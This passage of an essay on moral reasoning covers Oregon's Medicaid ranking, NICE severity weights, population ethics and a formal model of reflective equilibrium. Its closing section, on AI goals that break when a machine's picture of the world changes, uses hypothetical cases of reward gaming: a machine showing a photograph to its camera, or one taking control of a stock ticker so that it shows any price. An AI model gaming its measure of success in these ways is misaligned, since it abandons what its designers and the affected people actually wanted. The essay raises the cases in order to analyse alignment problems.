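Hadorn thought the list would have failed even with better data. He blamed its conflict with the "rule of rescue", a term the medical ethicist Albert Jonsen coined in 1986 for the conviction that we must save people who are about to die, even if the money would do more good elsewhere. According to *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, Jonsen thought this imperative had great moral significance but seemed to grow into a compulsion "more instinctive than rational".

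In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants. Defenders of the decision argued that thousands of people lacked even basic care. That December Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, died while his family was still raising money for a bone-marrow transplant, and the decision became a national controversy.

*Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* traces how later writers developed Jonsen's idea, ending with John McKie and Jeff Richardson, who defined the rule as an urge to rescue *identifiable* people from avoidable death. Coby Howard was identifiable, but the list ranked only treatments, so people who objected to appendectomy's place on it must have cared about saving lives even when they didn't know whose. That concern is easier to defend than the urge to rescue identifiable people, since it doesn't favour patients who appear on television.

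David Eddy, a doctor who specialized in medical decision-making, thought Oregon had not given cost-effectiveness a fair test. The commission's own report contains much evidence for this. Doctors had to describe each result by choosing one main symptom from a list of 24, and a single item covered toothache, missing teeth, a runny nose and any trouble hearing. Nobody could find out what it cost to leave most conditions untreated. When two subcommittees tried the formula with those costs, without them, and with no costs at all, they got three lists that did not resemble each other.

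Small errors could also move a treatment far up or down the list. If capping a tooth improved quality of life by 0.02 instead of 0.08, it would cost $476 per QALY and rank far below appendectomy. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The correlation for the 1990 list was −0.08, where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical and 0 that they were unrelated.

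If Eddy was right, the formula may not have left out anything important, and the remedy was to collect better data and calculate again. Hadorn's explanation implies that even a perfect calculation would omit something people value, which officials would have to add back or persuade people to do without. Both explanations are probably partly true. The data were too poor for the draft to show what a ranking by cost-effectiveness would look like. But even if researchers had confirmed every number in Hadorn's table, most people would still rather save one life than cap 150 teeth.

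### Ranking by category and by hand

The commissioners restored the lost value by sorting treatments into 17 categories and ranking the categories first. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 for its value to society, its value to a person who needs it, and its importance to a basic package of care. A commissioner might give infertility treatment 10 for its value to the patient but 2 for its value to society. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery ranked highest, and the commission's first example was appendectomy. Fillings for decayed teeth were in the tenth category.

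Within each category, the commissioners ordered treatments by how much they improved health. Standard theory would also divide the cost by that improvement, as Hadorn explains in *Oregon priority setting process*. The commissioners then moved items by hand wherever the order seemed unreasonable. They considered cost, among other things, at this stage, but it had almost no correlation with a treatment's final place among the 709 items (−0.04, compared with −0.47 for the improvement in health).

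The categories also restored values other than rescue. Palliative care for people close to death would score nothing on a formula that compares patients five years later, because they will be dead by then with or without it. The commission ranked this care seventh and called it essential, citing the compassion for dying people that Oregonians had expressed at public meetings.

Ranking by category has its own faults. The commission counted a condition as fatal if at least 1% of untreated patients would die of it, so a treatment could be in a high category even if nearly everyone would have survived without it. Commissioners also adjusted the list extensively by hand. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology*, a later scoring system needed hand adjustments for fewer than 5% of items, compared with over 70% under the method it replaced. If commissioners adjust a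 list until it looks right to them, they can't use it to discover that their own priorities are mistaken. Powers found the same fault in overfitted moral theories.

Still, the adjustments don't seem to have made the list less cost-effective. Tengs and colleagues compared the 1991 list with the published estimates and found a correlation of 0.39. The commissioners' judgment, even with its exceptions, matched good estimates of cost-effectiveness more closely than their first calculations had.

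### The objection about disability

Oregon needed federal permission to use the list, and in August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. He said the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act because it relied on a survey in which the general public had rated life with various disabilities.

Suppose surgeons can save either of two patients, who would each live another 20 years. One would recover fully, and the other would use a wheelchair and have a quality of life the public scores at 0.6. Saving the first produces 20 QALYs and saving the second only 12, so the formula gives less weight to the second patient's life. The categories had a similar effect, since preventing death with full recovery ranked above preventing death without it.

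Officials can't solve this by scoring life in a wheelchair as 1. The two lives would then count equally, but a treatment that enabled someone to walk again would count as having no benefit. People want to say both that a disabled person's life is worth as much as anyone else's and that curing a disability is worth paying for, but a formula that uses one score for both purposes can't reflect both.

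Oregon removed the survey ratings from its method. The Clinton administration approved the revised plan in March 1993, and the state began using the list the following year.

### What became of the list

Oregon kept using the list for more than three decades after it dropped the original formula. The Institute for Health Policy and Leadership describes a recent version with 662 pairs, of which the state paid for the first 472. The point of the ranking had been to let the legislature decide where to draw the funding line, but in 2012 the federal government stopped letting Oregon move the line if this would reduce benefits. The line hasn't moved since, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*.

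In 2022 federal officials agreed to renew Oregon's programme only if the state phased out its special permission for the list by January 1, 2027. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that after this date it can no longer refuse to cover a treatment because of its rank. In *Notice of Intent*, Wilson (2026) announced that the state would submit its plan for the change on June 30, 2026. Some people who worked with the list have objected, and COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025) reports complaints that officials hadn't properly estimated the effects of ending it.

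Oregon will instead cover medically necessary treatments, which the state defines as those needed for diagnosis or treatment and backed by science. The commission that now maintains the list will help set the criteria. The state is returning to the concept of need that it set out to replace in 1989, though with much more evidence about which treatments work.

### Severity weights in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether England's National Health Service should pay for new drugs, still uses the QALY but has changed how it applies the measure. It too had met public resistance. In 2005 health officials in Stoke refused to pay for a patient's breast cancer drug, Herceptin, then reversed their decision under pressure. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* argues that cases like this led NICE in 2009 to relax its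 cost limit for drugs that extend the lives of people near death.

In 2022 NICE replaced that rule with weights for severity, which apply to any disease. NICE multiplies the benefit of a new drug by 1.2 if it estimates that patients under existing care will lose at least 85% of the QALYs they could otherwise expect, and by 1.7 if they will lose at least 95%. Patients can also qualify if they will lose a large enough number of QALYs.

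For example, a man who could have expected 10 more QALYs may expect only 1 because of his illness. He has lost 90%, so any QALYs he gains from treatment are weighted by 1.2. If a drug costs £16,000 and gives him half a QALY, it costs £32,000 per QALY before weighting and about £26,700 after, which could decide whether the health service pays for it.

Giving QALYs from appendectomies a weight of 1.7 would have fixed Oregon's most embarrassing result. Appendectomies would have cost about $73 per weighted QALY, while jaw splints would have stayed at $123. Weights also limit how much priority the sickest patients get, which Oregon's categories did not do systematically. With a weight of 1.7, a migraine treatment would still rank above a drug for dying patients that costs ten times as much per QALY.

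However, NICE did not base its weights on how much the public thinks severity should count. According to NICE's *Board meeting* paper of September 2024, the new rule had to cost no more overall than the old one, because larger weights would take care away from other patients. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?* compared the weights with public opinion, using a survey of 997 people in England and Wales. The researchers asked what loss of health counts as severe, and how many patients with a milder disease would have to benefit for that to be worth as much as helping a given number with a worse one.

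On average, people called a disease severe if it took away about 50% of a patient's future health, and very severe if it took away about 65%. The weight they gave to the worst-off patients levelled off at a median of 1.75, close to NICE's maximum of 1.7, so the main disagreement is about which patients should qualify for extra weight. Few drugs qualify in practice. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals* found that companies claimed the extra weight in only 38 of 280 appraisals published from 2023 to 2026, and the independent assessors disputed many of those claims.

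Pharmacy Business' *People willing to pay more for medicines to treat severe conditions* reports that the drug industry's trade association, whose members would gain from looser cut-offs, commissioned and paid for the survey. That is a reason to want an independent study, though it doesn't make the answers wrong. NICE's own public dialogue involved only about two dozen people. NICE says in *Questions from the public* (2026) that it has helped commission a larger survey, which could inform the weights.

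Even a very good survey would leave NICE with two choices. If NICE adopted the public's lower cut-offs without a larger budget, it would have to either reduce the weights or pay for less care for everyone else. It would also have to decide whether the public's preference for severely ill patients is a value it should respect or partly the compulsion that Jonsen described.

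## Population ethics, where some conviction has to go

Oregon's commissioners accommodated rescue by adding categories to their ranking, which made their method more complicated. Philosophers who compare populations of different sizes can't keep all of their convictions by making a theory more complicated, because no theory is consistent with all of them.

Population ethics deals with how good or bad it is for more or fewer people to exist, given how well their lives go. Parfit framed the modern debate in *Reasons and Persons*, where he presented its best-known problem, the mere addition paradox.

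### The mere addition paradox

Suppose a number measures how well each life goes, with 100 for a superb life and 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Population A consists of ten people at 100. Now add ten people at 20, on an island that the first ten never hear of. The newcomers are glad to be alive, nobody is worse off because of them, and nobody has treated them unjustly. Parfit called this a "mere addition" and called the enlarged population A+. It is hard to see how the addition could make things worse.

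Population B has twenty people at 70. Its total is 1,400 and its average is 70, compared with 1,200 and 60 for A+, and it has no inequality, so B seems better than A+. A therefore can't be better than B. If it were, A would also be better than A+, and the addition would have made things worse after all.

The same two steps work on B, and on whatever comes after it.

| Round | Start | People added | Average after addition | After levelling |
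|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 at 100 | 10 at 20 | 60 | 20 at 70 |
| 2 | 20 at 70 | 20 at 10 | 40 | 40 at 45 |
| 3 | 40 at 45 | 40 at 5 | 25 | 80 at 28 |
| 4 | 80 at 28 | 80 at 2 | 15 | 160 at 17 |

Three more rounds, adding people at 1 each time, can produce 1,280 people at 4. The argument leads toward what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

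Each round shows only that the later population is *not worse* than the earlier one. A chain of such comparisons can break if some populations are too different to rank exactly, and Parfit relied on this kind of imprecision in his last attempts to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. But Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gives an argument that needs only one round. It starts with ten people at 100. The first change raises them to 101 and adds 990 people at 1, so it benefits everyone who already existed and adds only lives worth living. The second change brings all 1,000 people to 3, which raises the total from 2,000 to 3,000 and removes the inequality. If both changes are improvements, 1,000 people at 3 are better than ten at 100.

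Four convictions conflict here: adding good lives in this way doesn't make things worse, levelling up to a higher average is an improvement, "better than" is transitive (if X is better than Y and Y than Z, then X is better than Z), and the few superb lives are better than the crowd of poor ones. The total view, which ranks populations by the sum of their welfare, gives up the preference for the few superb lives. The average view gives up the conviction that adding good lives doesn't make things worse, and so implies that a couple can make the world worse by having a happy child who is slightly less happy than average. Larry Temkin has questioned transitivity, but someone who drops it may face three options that are each worse than another, with no best one to choose. Rejecting the levelling step means defending a world in which 990 people stay at 1 so that ten can have 101.

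### What Arrhenius proved

Parfit hoped somebody would find a theory, which he called Theory X, that avoided the repugnant conclusion without implying anything as bad. Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1989 that no such theory was possible, and Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of impossibility theorems, the first published in 2000. Arrhenius lists conditions that nearly everyone would want a ranking of populations to meet and shows that no ranking based on welfare meets them all.

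His theorem of 2000 has six conditions. One is that the ranking should avoid the repugnant conclusion. Another is that an equal population should never be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower total welfare. A third is that adding people with bad lives should never be better than adding people with good lives. The conditions are hard to reject because they require so little. The third, for example, allows a theorist to think that adding happy people is bad, as long as she doesn't think that adding tormented people would be better.

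Even so, familiar theories break it. Suppose a theorist avoids the repugnant conclusion by counting a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above 10. On this "critical-level" view, adding 100 people at 5 counts as −5 for each person, or −500 in total. Adding one person in agony at −50 counts as −60. The theorist has to prefer adding the person in agony to adding 100 people who would be glad to be alive.

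Population ethics differs from the trolley cases, where Kamm could protect almost every judgment by adding a clause, because here a clause that protects one conviction violates another. A pluralist who is happy to have a long list of values therefore has the same problem as a monist. The theorems don't show which conviction we should give up.

The impossibility theorems don't quite show that everyone must give up a conviction, because they apply to exact conditions and most people's convictions are vaguer than that. Someone who is sure that a crowd of drab lives is worse than a few superb ones may have pictured lives so drab that they belong below 0 on the welfare scale. If so, she can accept the repugnant conclusion, which concerns lives just above 0, without giving up anything she cared about. But anyone who understands the scale and still prefers the few superb lives has to choose which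 conviction to give up.

### The statement of 2021

For decades, many philosophers treated the repugnant conclusion as a sufficient reason to reject any theory that implies it. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 co-authors (2021) agree that such a theory may still be adequate, and that its other properties matter and may prove decisive. They also agree that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, even though many plausible principles imply it. They neither endorse the conclusion nor deny that avoiding it would be desirable.

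Those who agree on this do so for different reasons, and some reject arguments that others rely on. Some distrust the intuition because people can't grasp very large numbers and are bad at adding up many small amounts. People may also imagine themselves living in one of the two populations and prefer the one where they would be better off.

People resist adding up small benefits even when the numbers involved are not huge. Oregonians rejected a formula under which 150 tooth caps were worth about as much as one appendectomy, and anyone can imagine 150 people with toothache. The resistance could still be an error, but critics of the intuition need an explanation other than the difficulty of imagining large numbers.

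Another approach is to show that rival theories have the same problem. Suppose 100 people in the past had wretched lives, each with a welfare of −50, and we can now add either ten people at 100 or 10,000 people at 1. The average welfare of everyone who ever lives would be about −36 if we add the ten and about 0.5 if we add the 10,000. So the average view, which philosophers usually describe as avoiding the repugnant conclusion, favors the 10,000 barely good lives. If every serious theory implies something like this, we can't use that implication to choose between them.

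Some of the authors also point out that the huge population may never be possible, so theories that disagree about it could agree about every real decision. Powers, who warned ethicists against revising their models to suit strange cases, might sympathize. But an impossible case can reveal what someone values, as Nozick's experience machine did. Other authors doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for anyone to assess the conclusion.

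The 29 signatures may add little to these arguments. Agreement among people who start from different premises can be evidence, as with Huemer's witnesses, but only if they judge independently, and many of the signatories work at the same few institutes. A reader who rejects all of their arguments learns only that some specialists disagree with her. The claim they share is also weak, since she could accept that the repugnant conclusion doesn't rule a theory out and still hold it heavily against any theory that implies it.

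That is still a real change, because a conviction that could rule out any theory now only has some weight against others, and how much is left open. Parfit had moved in a similar direction. Zuber and colleagues quote a 2017 paper in which he called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because an implausible conclusion isn't enough to justify rejecting a strong argument.

### What the public thinks about populations

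Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions about these cases. In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues tested other people's intuitions in nine experiments with 5,776 participants.

Participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. They generally didn't share Jan Narveson's view, which has attracted many philosophers, that we should favor making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. They therefore had some sympathy with the first step of the paradox. They preferred populations with more total welfare, but also populations with higher average welfare, so they were drawn to both theories.

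Participants favored a higher average strongly enough to judge it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised the average, for example by adding someone at −80 to ten people at −90. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the better total became stronger. This slightly supports the total view, though a few minutes' reflection during an online survey is far from reflective equilibrium.

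The researchers also asked how many people in a world of 1,000 would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture, the average answer was about 76%. Perhaps participants thought that torture is worse than love is good, so in the next experiment Caviola and colleagues gave 356 participants a scale from −100 to 100, on which mild unhappiness was −1 and mild happiness was 1. The last column of the table shows the share of happy people at which happiness and unhappiness add up to zero.

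| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share required | Share at which the total is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

The first two rows fit the idea that people give suffering extra weight, but no single weight fits the last two. In the third row participants demanded less happiness than simple addition requires, and in the fourth they demanded far more. They may have felt that a clear majority ought to be happy, and then adjusted this only a little for how happy or unhappy everyone was.

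Ordinary people seem to have the conflicting convictions that philosophers attribute to them, but their answers vary too little with the numbers to show how much each conviction should count. On Hanson's account of curve-fitting, errors this large are a reason to prefer simpler principles. In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the research, one of the researchers said the work was mainly meant to be descriptive and urged caution about simply accepting lay people's intuitive reactions.

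### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

If no theory is consistent with all of a person's convictions, she needs some way to compare what she would have to give up to accept each theory. Most philosophers would tell her to seek reflective equilibrium, but they rarely specify how to adjust judgments and principles to each other. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into a model that a computer can run.

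The model starts with a pool of sentences about some topic, together with their negations, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. An agent's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, and they may contradict one another in ways she hasn't noticed. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same pool. She keeps her commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the best overall score, then keeps that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that score best overall. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything.

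Three measures make up the score. N is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

- **Account** measures how well the theory and the current commitments agree: A = 1 − (a/N)². To find a, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but on which the agent has no commitment.
- **Systematicity** measures how much the theory gets from few principles: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences they imply, including themselves. An empty theory scores 0.
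- **Faithfulness** measures how much of her starting point the agent has kept: F = 1 − (f/N)², where f is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or now denies. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

Z = αA × A + αS × S + αF × F

The mere addition paradox makes a small test case. The example is not from the paper, but it uses the paper's functions and the weights from its examples: 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. The pool's six sentences are the four convictions, the total view and the average view. The agent starts with the four convictions, which can't all be true.

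The total view implies three of the four convictions and contradicts the conviction that the few superb lives are better. The average view also implies three, but contradicts the conviction about adding good lives. Each view is a single principle, so each scores 1 for systematicity. If the agent accepts everything her theory implies, account is also 1. She has then denied one initial commitment, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/6)², or 0.972. Both views get an overall score of 0.997, higher than any other combination of theory and commitments.

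When theories tie for best in the model, an agent keeps the one she already holds if it is among them. So someone who held either the average view or the total view before she met the paradox would keep it. Dai had suspected that people with identical intuitions could become utilitarians or egoists depending on which theory they met first, and the model's rule for ties likewise makes the outcome depend on which theory the agent held before.

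One more conviction can break the tie. Suppose the agent also starts out believing that adding suffering people never improves a miserable world. The total view implies this and the average view contradicts it, so the total view now scores 0.998 and the average view 0.992, and she adopts the total view even if she began with the average view. But the survey participants tended to accept such additions when they raised the average. An agent who starts with that judgment ends up with the average view, by the same calculation. The model can resolve a contradiction, but the result depends on the agent's starting convictions.

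An agent can also give up convictions that don't contradict each other. In one of the paper's examples, she starts with five consistent commitments. No available principle implies all five, but one implies three of them, contradicts the fourth and has no bearing on the fifth. She adopts that principle and gives up the other two commitments. Her score is 0.992, compared with 0.820 if she had kept all five and listed each as a separate principle. She gives up the two commitments only because her weights favor a simple theory, whereas in population ethics logic forces her to give something up.

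### How the weights decide the result

A simplified linear example shows how much depends on the weights. It measures faithfulness as the share of initial commitments the agent keeps, instead of using the squared formula. The agent has eight convictions about populations and is choosing between two theories that each fit her revised commitments perfectly. The weights are 0.4 for account, 0.4 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness.

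| | Account | Systematicity | Initial commitments kept | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple theory | 1 | 0.8 | 5 of 8 (0.625) | 0.4 + 0.32 + 0.125 = 0.845 |
| Complex theory | 1 | 0.4 | 7 of 8 (0.875) | 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.175 = 0.735 |

The simple theory scores higher overall, although she has to give up two more convictions to accept it. It is 0.4 points higher on systematicity and 0.25 points lower on faithfulness, so the complex theory would come out ahead only if faithfulness had more than 1.6 times the weight of systematicity (0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6).

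The shape of the function matters too. If the eight convictions make up the whole pool, the original squared formula gives faithfulness scores of 0.859 and 0.984. The difference is only 0.125, so with the same systematicity scores, faithfulness would have to weigh more than 3.2 times as much as systematicity for someone to keep her old convictions, which is double the weight needed without the square. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024), which studies the model and three variants, notes that nobody had given a reason for the square.

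Freivogel and Cacean simulated 576,000 combinations of variants, starting commitments, inferential links and weights. No variant was best in every respect, and how well each did depended heavily on the weights. All of them dealt well with inconsistency when account had more weight than faithfulness. But it was fairly rare to reach the ideal result, which is the best-scoring state with a theory that implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else.

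Freivogel and Cacean proved that, in the linear variants, if account weighs more than faithfulness, the agent's theory and commitments always match completely in her best state. If faithfulness weighs more, her best state keeps every initial commitment. In this second case, someone facing the mere addition paradox goes on believing all four convictions and remains inconsistent. So there is a limit to how conservative (in Ngo's sense) she can be if she wants the method to help her.

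Critics have more often complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, however it is described. According to Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), Richard Brandt thought it was little more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tested the complaint in 11,250 simulated set-ups by comparing the model with two deliberately conservative procedures. One looks for the smallest set of principles behind the initial commitments and then fits the commitments to it. The other drops a commitment at random if the commitments are inconsistent, and otherwise changes nothing.

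The model did clearly better than these procedures only with certain weights, mostly those that favored account and systematicity. This result supports the claim that reflective equilibrium need not be too conservative, which is weaker than Freivogel's conclusion that it is not. An agent who gives little weight to her starting point will move further from it, and a critic can reply that the method does not require her to choose such weights.

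Freivogel has also studied whether people who use the method come to agree. According to Brun, Betz and Beisbart, he found that an agent with a given starting point fairly often has only one possible result. Agents with different starting points much more rarely reach the same result, though they tend to end up closer together than they began. He doesn't think the remaining disagreement is a problem, because more than one position may be justified.

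The main objection to the model is that it doesn't show which weights are right. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and consider several answers. Perhaps certain weights are part of what reflective equilibrium is, and philosophers could find them by checking which produce plausible results. Perhaps the right weights vary with the topic, or each person may choose her own. The first answer is close to circular in population ethics, where people disagree about which results are plausible. If each person may choose, a utilitarian and her critic can both be in equilibrium without either having made a mistake the other could point out. A realist might set the weights by asking how probable each theory is, as Zhao suggests, but an anti-realist can't do this.

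Defenders can reply that no general method should have to answer this. Beisbart and Brun similarly argue that a general theory of justification needn't determine which moral intuitions are credible. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who has worked through the paradox and wants to know whether to give up her preference for the few superb lives.

The model also treats every commitment as equally important, though Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to add weights for these as well. Without them, giving up the belief that torture is wrong counts against an agent as much as giving up a hunch about populations of ten billion. The model also measures simplicity by counting principles, so a long principle full of exceptions counts as one unless the modeller keeps it out of the pool. For example, Kant's principle about persons could count as perfectly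 simple even with the clause about husbands attached.

Still, the model makes it easier to see what some disagreements are about. Two people may start with the same convictions and accept the same inferences in the mere addition paradox, yet adopt different theories, one simple and one complex. If they work out their scores, they may find that they disagree only about whether faithfulness should have more than 1.6 times the weight of systematicity.

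## Artificial agents whose picture of the world changes

A person who doubts one of her moral concepts can consult her feelings about particular cases, but a machine may have only its programmers' definition, written in terms that its later picture of the world no longer contains. Dai's coin-collecting robot crashed when its picture of the world changed in this way. A machine could also keep working and pursue something nobody intended.

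### A machine that makes diamonds

The LessWrong article *ontology identification* describes a machine with the seemingly simple goal of turning as much matter as possible into diamond, which consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. In the machine's ontology, atoms are basic objects with type numbers, and carbon is type 6. The programmers tell the machine to count type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of the same type. If the machine then adopts nuclear physics, its new ontology contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects, so nothing counts as diamond under the old definition.

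A chemist would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, plus their electrons, and carry on as before. According to the article, nobody had a formula that would make a machine do the same. The programmers could forbid any theory without basic atoms, but the machine would then have to explain quantum experiments using atoms alone. Its simplest explanation might be that a giant computer made of basic atoms is simulating everything it observes. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer and ignore the carbon around it. Defining the goal as seeing diamonds would not help either, since the machine could hold a photograph of one in front of its camera.

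Even the chemist's translation leaves some cases undecided. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. A jeweller might count it as carbon, while a customer worried about radiation might not want it in her ring. The article compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter. Someone who has always cared about people as whole minds learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have many but not all of them. She could know exactly which parts chimpanzees have and still have to decide how much to care about them.

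### De Blanc's corridor

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc proposed a procedure for translating a goal from one ontology to another and tried it on a very small example. A robot represents a corridor as four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays in place if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that square has a utility of 1 and the others 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

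De Blanc translates each new square back into the old ones. His map, φ, gives the probability that new square s corresponds to old square t. The utility of a new square is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over the old squares t

To choose φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each ontology simulate the other. For example, one map translates a new square into old squares, the old ontology predicts what happens there if the robot moves right, and the other map translates the result back. This result should be close to the new ontology's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, for moves to the left, and for sensor readings. De Blanc scores each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that grows as the translated prediction gives less probability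 to outcomes that are likely under the direct one. He wants the maps with the lowest total penalty.

His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. This was the best result from ten runs:

| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
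| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the new right end corresponds to the old one, so it gets a utility of 1 and the robot goes there, as most people would expect.

The middle square has no single counterpart in the old ontology. If the robot's goal had been to stand on old square 2, the middle square would now be worth about half as much as new square 2. The match is also rough. Moving right from the middle square always takes the robot to square 4, but a prediction made through the old ontology gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.5.

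The procedure doesn't always give the same answer, either. The program got stuck on several different maps when it started from different points, because no small change could improve any of them. De Blanc also allowed, "stretching plausibility a bit", that the robot might aim for the square next to the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected. That would be correct if the programmers had wanted the robot three steps from the left end, perhaps under a lamp. If the corridor had four squares, the lamp would be at the right end, but with five it is above square 4. De Blanc's method considers only how the squares connect and what the sensors show, so it can't take account of why the programmers chose the goal. He called it ad hoc and said it would need too much computation for large ontologies.

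### Concepts that splinter

When the corridor grew, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" stopped referring to the same square. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman call it *model splintering* when concepts that work in one model of the world fail in the next. A goal that depends on such a concept fails too, which they call *value splintering*. Extending the concept to the new model is *concept extrapolation*, or *value extrapolation* when the concept is a value or a goal.

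*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which people once defined as the heart stopping. A police robot with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The old definition worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain used to go together. When surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, doctors had to decide which of these mattered and chose the brain. Franklin and colleagues think every concept outside mathematics refers to a cluster of features like this, so any such concept could splinter if its features stopped occurring together. They mention a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to detect the chest drains that doctors use to treat them.

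Sometimes an old concept has several successors. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says the everyday idea of temperature led both to the physicist's quantity and to the study of how warm things feel. He therefore wants a machine to keep several extrapolations open. His group built a test in which the training images of smiling people have the word "happy" printed on them and those of unsmiling people have "sad". A program trained on these could be responding to the faces or to the words. When it is shown a smiling face with "sad" printed on it, it should produce both candidates for what its reward meant. The machine can go ahead with a plan that does well on every candidate, but it should act cautiously or ask someone if the candidates disagree.

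This is sensible, but there may be very many candidates. When Armstrong's group trained a program on pictures of one digit above another identical digit, people saw two features it might use, the top digit and the bottom one. The program could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of a zero. Armstrong proposes separating only the features that no longer occur together in new pictures. This keeps the list short but leaves out features that only start to occur separately later.

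Asking the programmers also has limits. The machine has to identify them first, and *ontology identification* points out that its definition of a programmer may have broken down along with its other definitions. The programmers may also not know the answer if their own concept has split into several. Armstrong accepts that no method will work in some cases, because there will be too many options and mistakes will do too much harm. He thinks experiments will do more than theory to show how often human values create such cases.

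### Contraception and the choice of judge

Before reliable contraception, people who had sex usually had to accept that children might follow. Contraception let them have sex without conceiving. Many people would now say that sex was always valuable in itself and that contraception preserved this value. Others would say that people used to value a union open to children, and that their descendants replaced this value with a different one. People surveyed before contraception would probably have given mixed answers. To claim that the true value survived, we have to decide whose answers count and how to interpret them.

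One reply is that the desire for sex and the desire for children always had separate causes, so there was never a single value to split. That is plausible for the desires, but people also had moral beliefs about what sex was for, and many of those beliefs changed.

The same problem arises for machines. Suppose a company tells a machine to raise its share price and uses the stock ticker to measure success. Once the machine can control the ticker, it can make it show any price, however high. The machine would then achieve its goal perfectly by that measure, but the shareholders would say it had abandoned the goal.

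If the machine asks for guidance, the answer may depend on when it asks, because people who have lived with a change may judge it by the values it gave them. Armstrong's favourite example of successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Most people today agree that this was a success, but they already believe in votes for women. Some signers of the Declaration of Independence might have said their principle had been replaced. Agreement after the fact is therefore weak evidence that a value was preserved, even if the later view is right.

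### Yudkowsky's proposal to rescue values

Yudkowsky, who argued that human values are complex, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to drop a value. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he proposes a default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, whether or not they feel it. When scientists show that heat is the disordered motion of particles, some of these people despair because warmth is not a basic property in physics. Yudkowsky would tell them that a bath is as warm as it ever was. He thinks people who say "There is really no such thing as heat" are adding to the physics a judgment that only basic things can matter. By the same rule, the diamond machine should value suitably arranged nuclei with six protons.

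He suggests asking what you would have valued if you had always known the facts and nobody had told you to be upset about them. This question is useful for people who are upset only because the facts are new to them. It is less useful with free will, because someone who grew up knowing the sceptic's arguments might never have believed in deserved punishment.

Yudkowsky admits that consistency alone doesn't support his rule. A person who stops caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one who cares about moving particles, and someone who is still confused could become either. He appeals to the feelings she already has, which make caring about the particles more attractive. That is a reasonable way to argue with a person, because her feelings persist while she thinks. But a machine would have no reason to rescue its old goal unless its designers had given it something that functions like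 those feelings.

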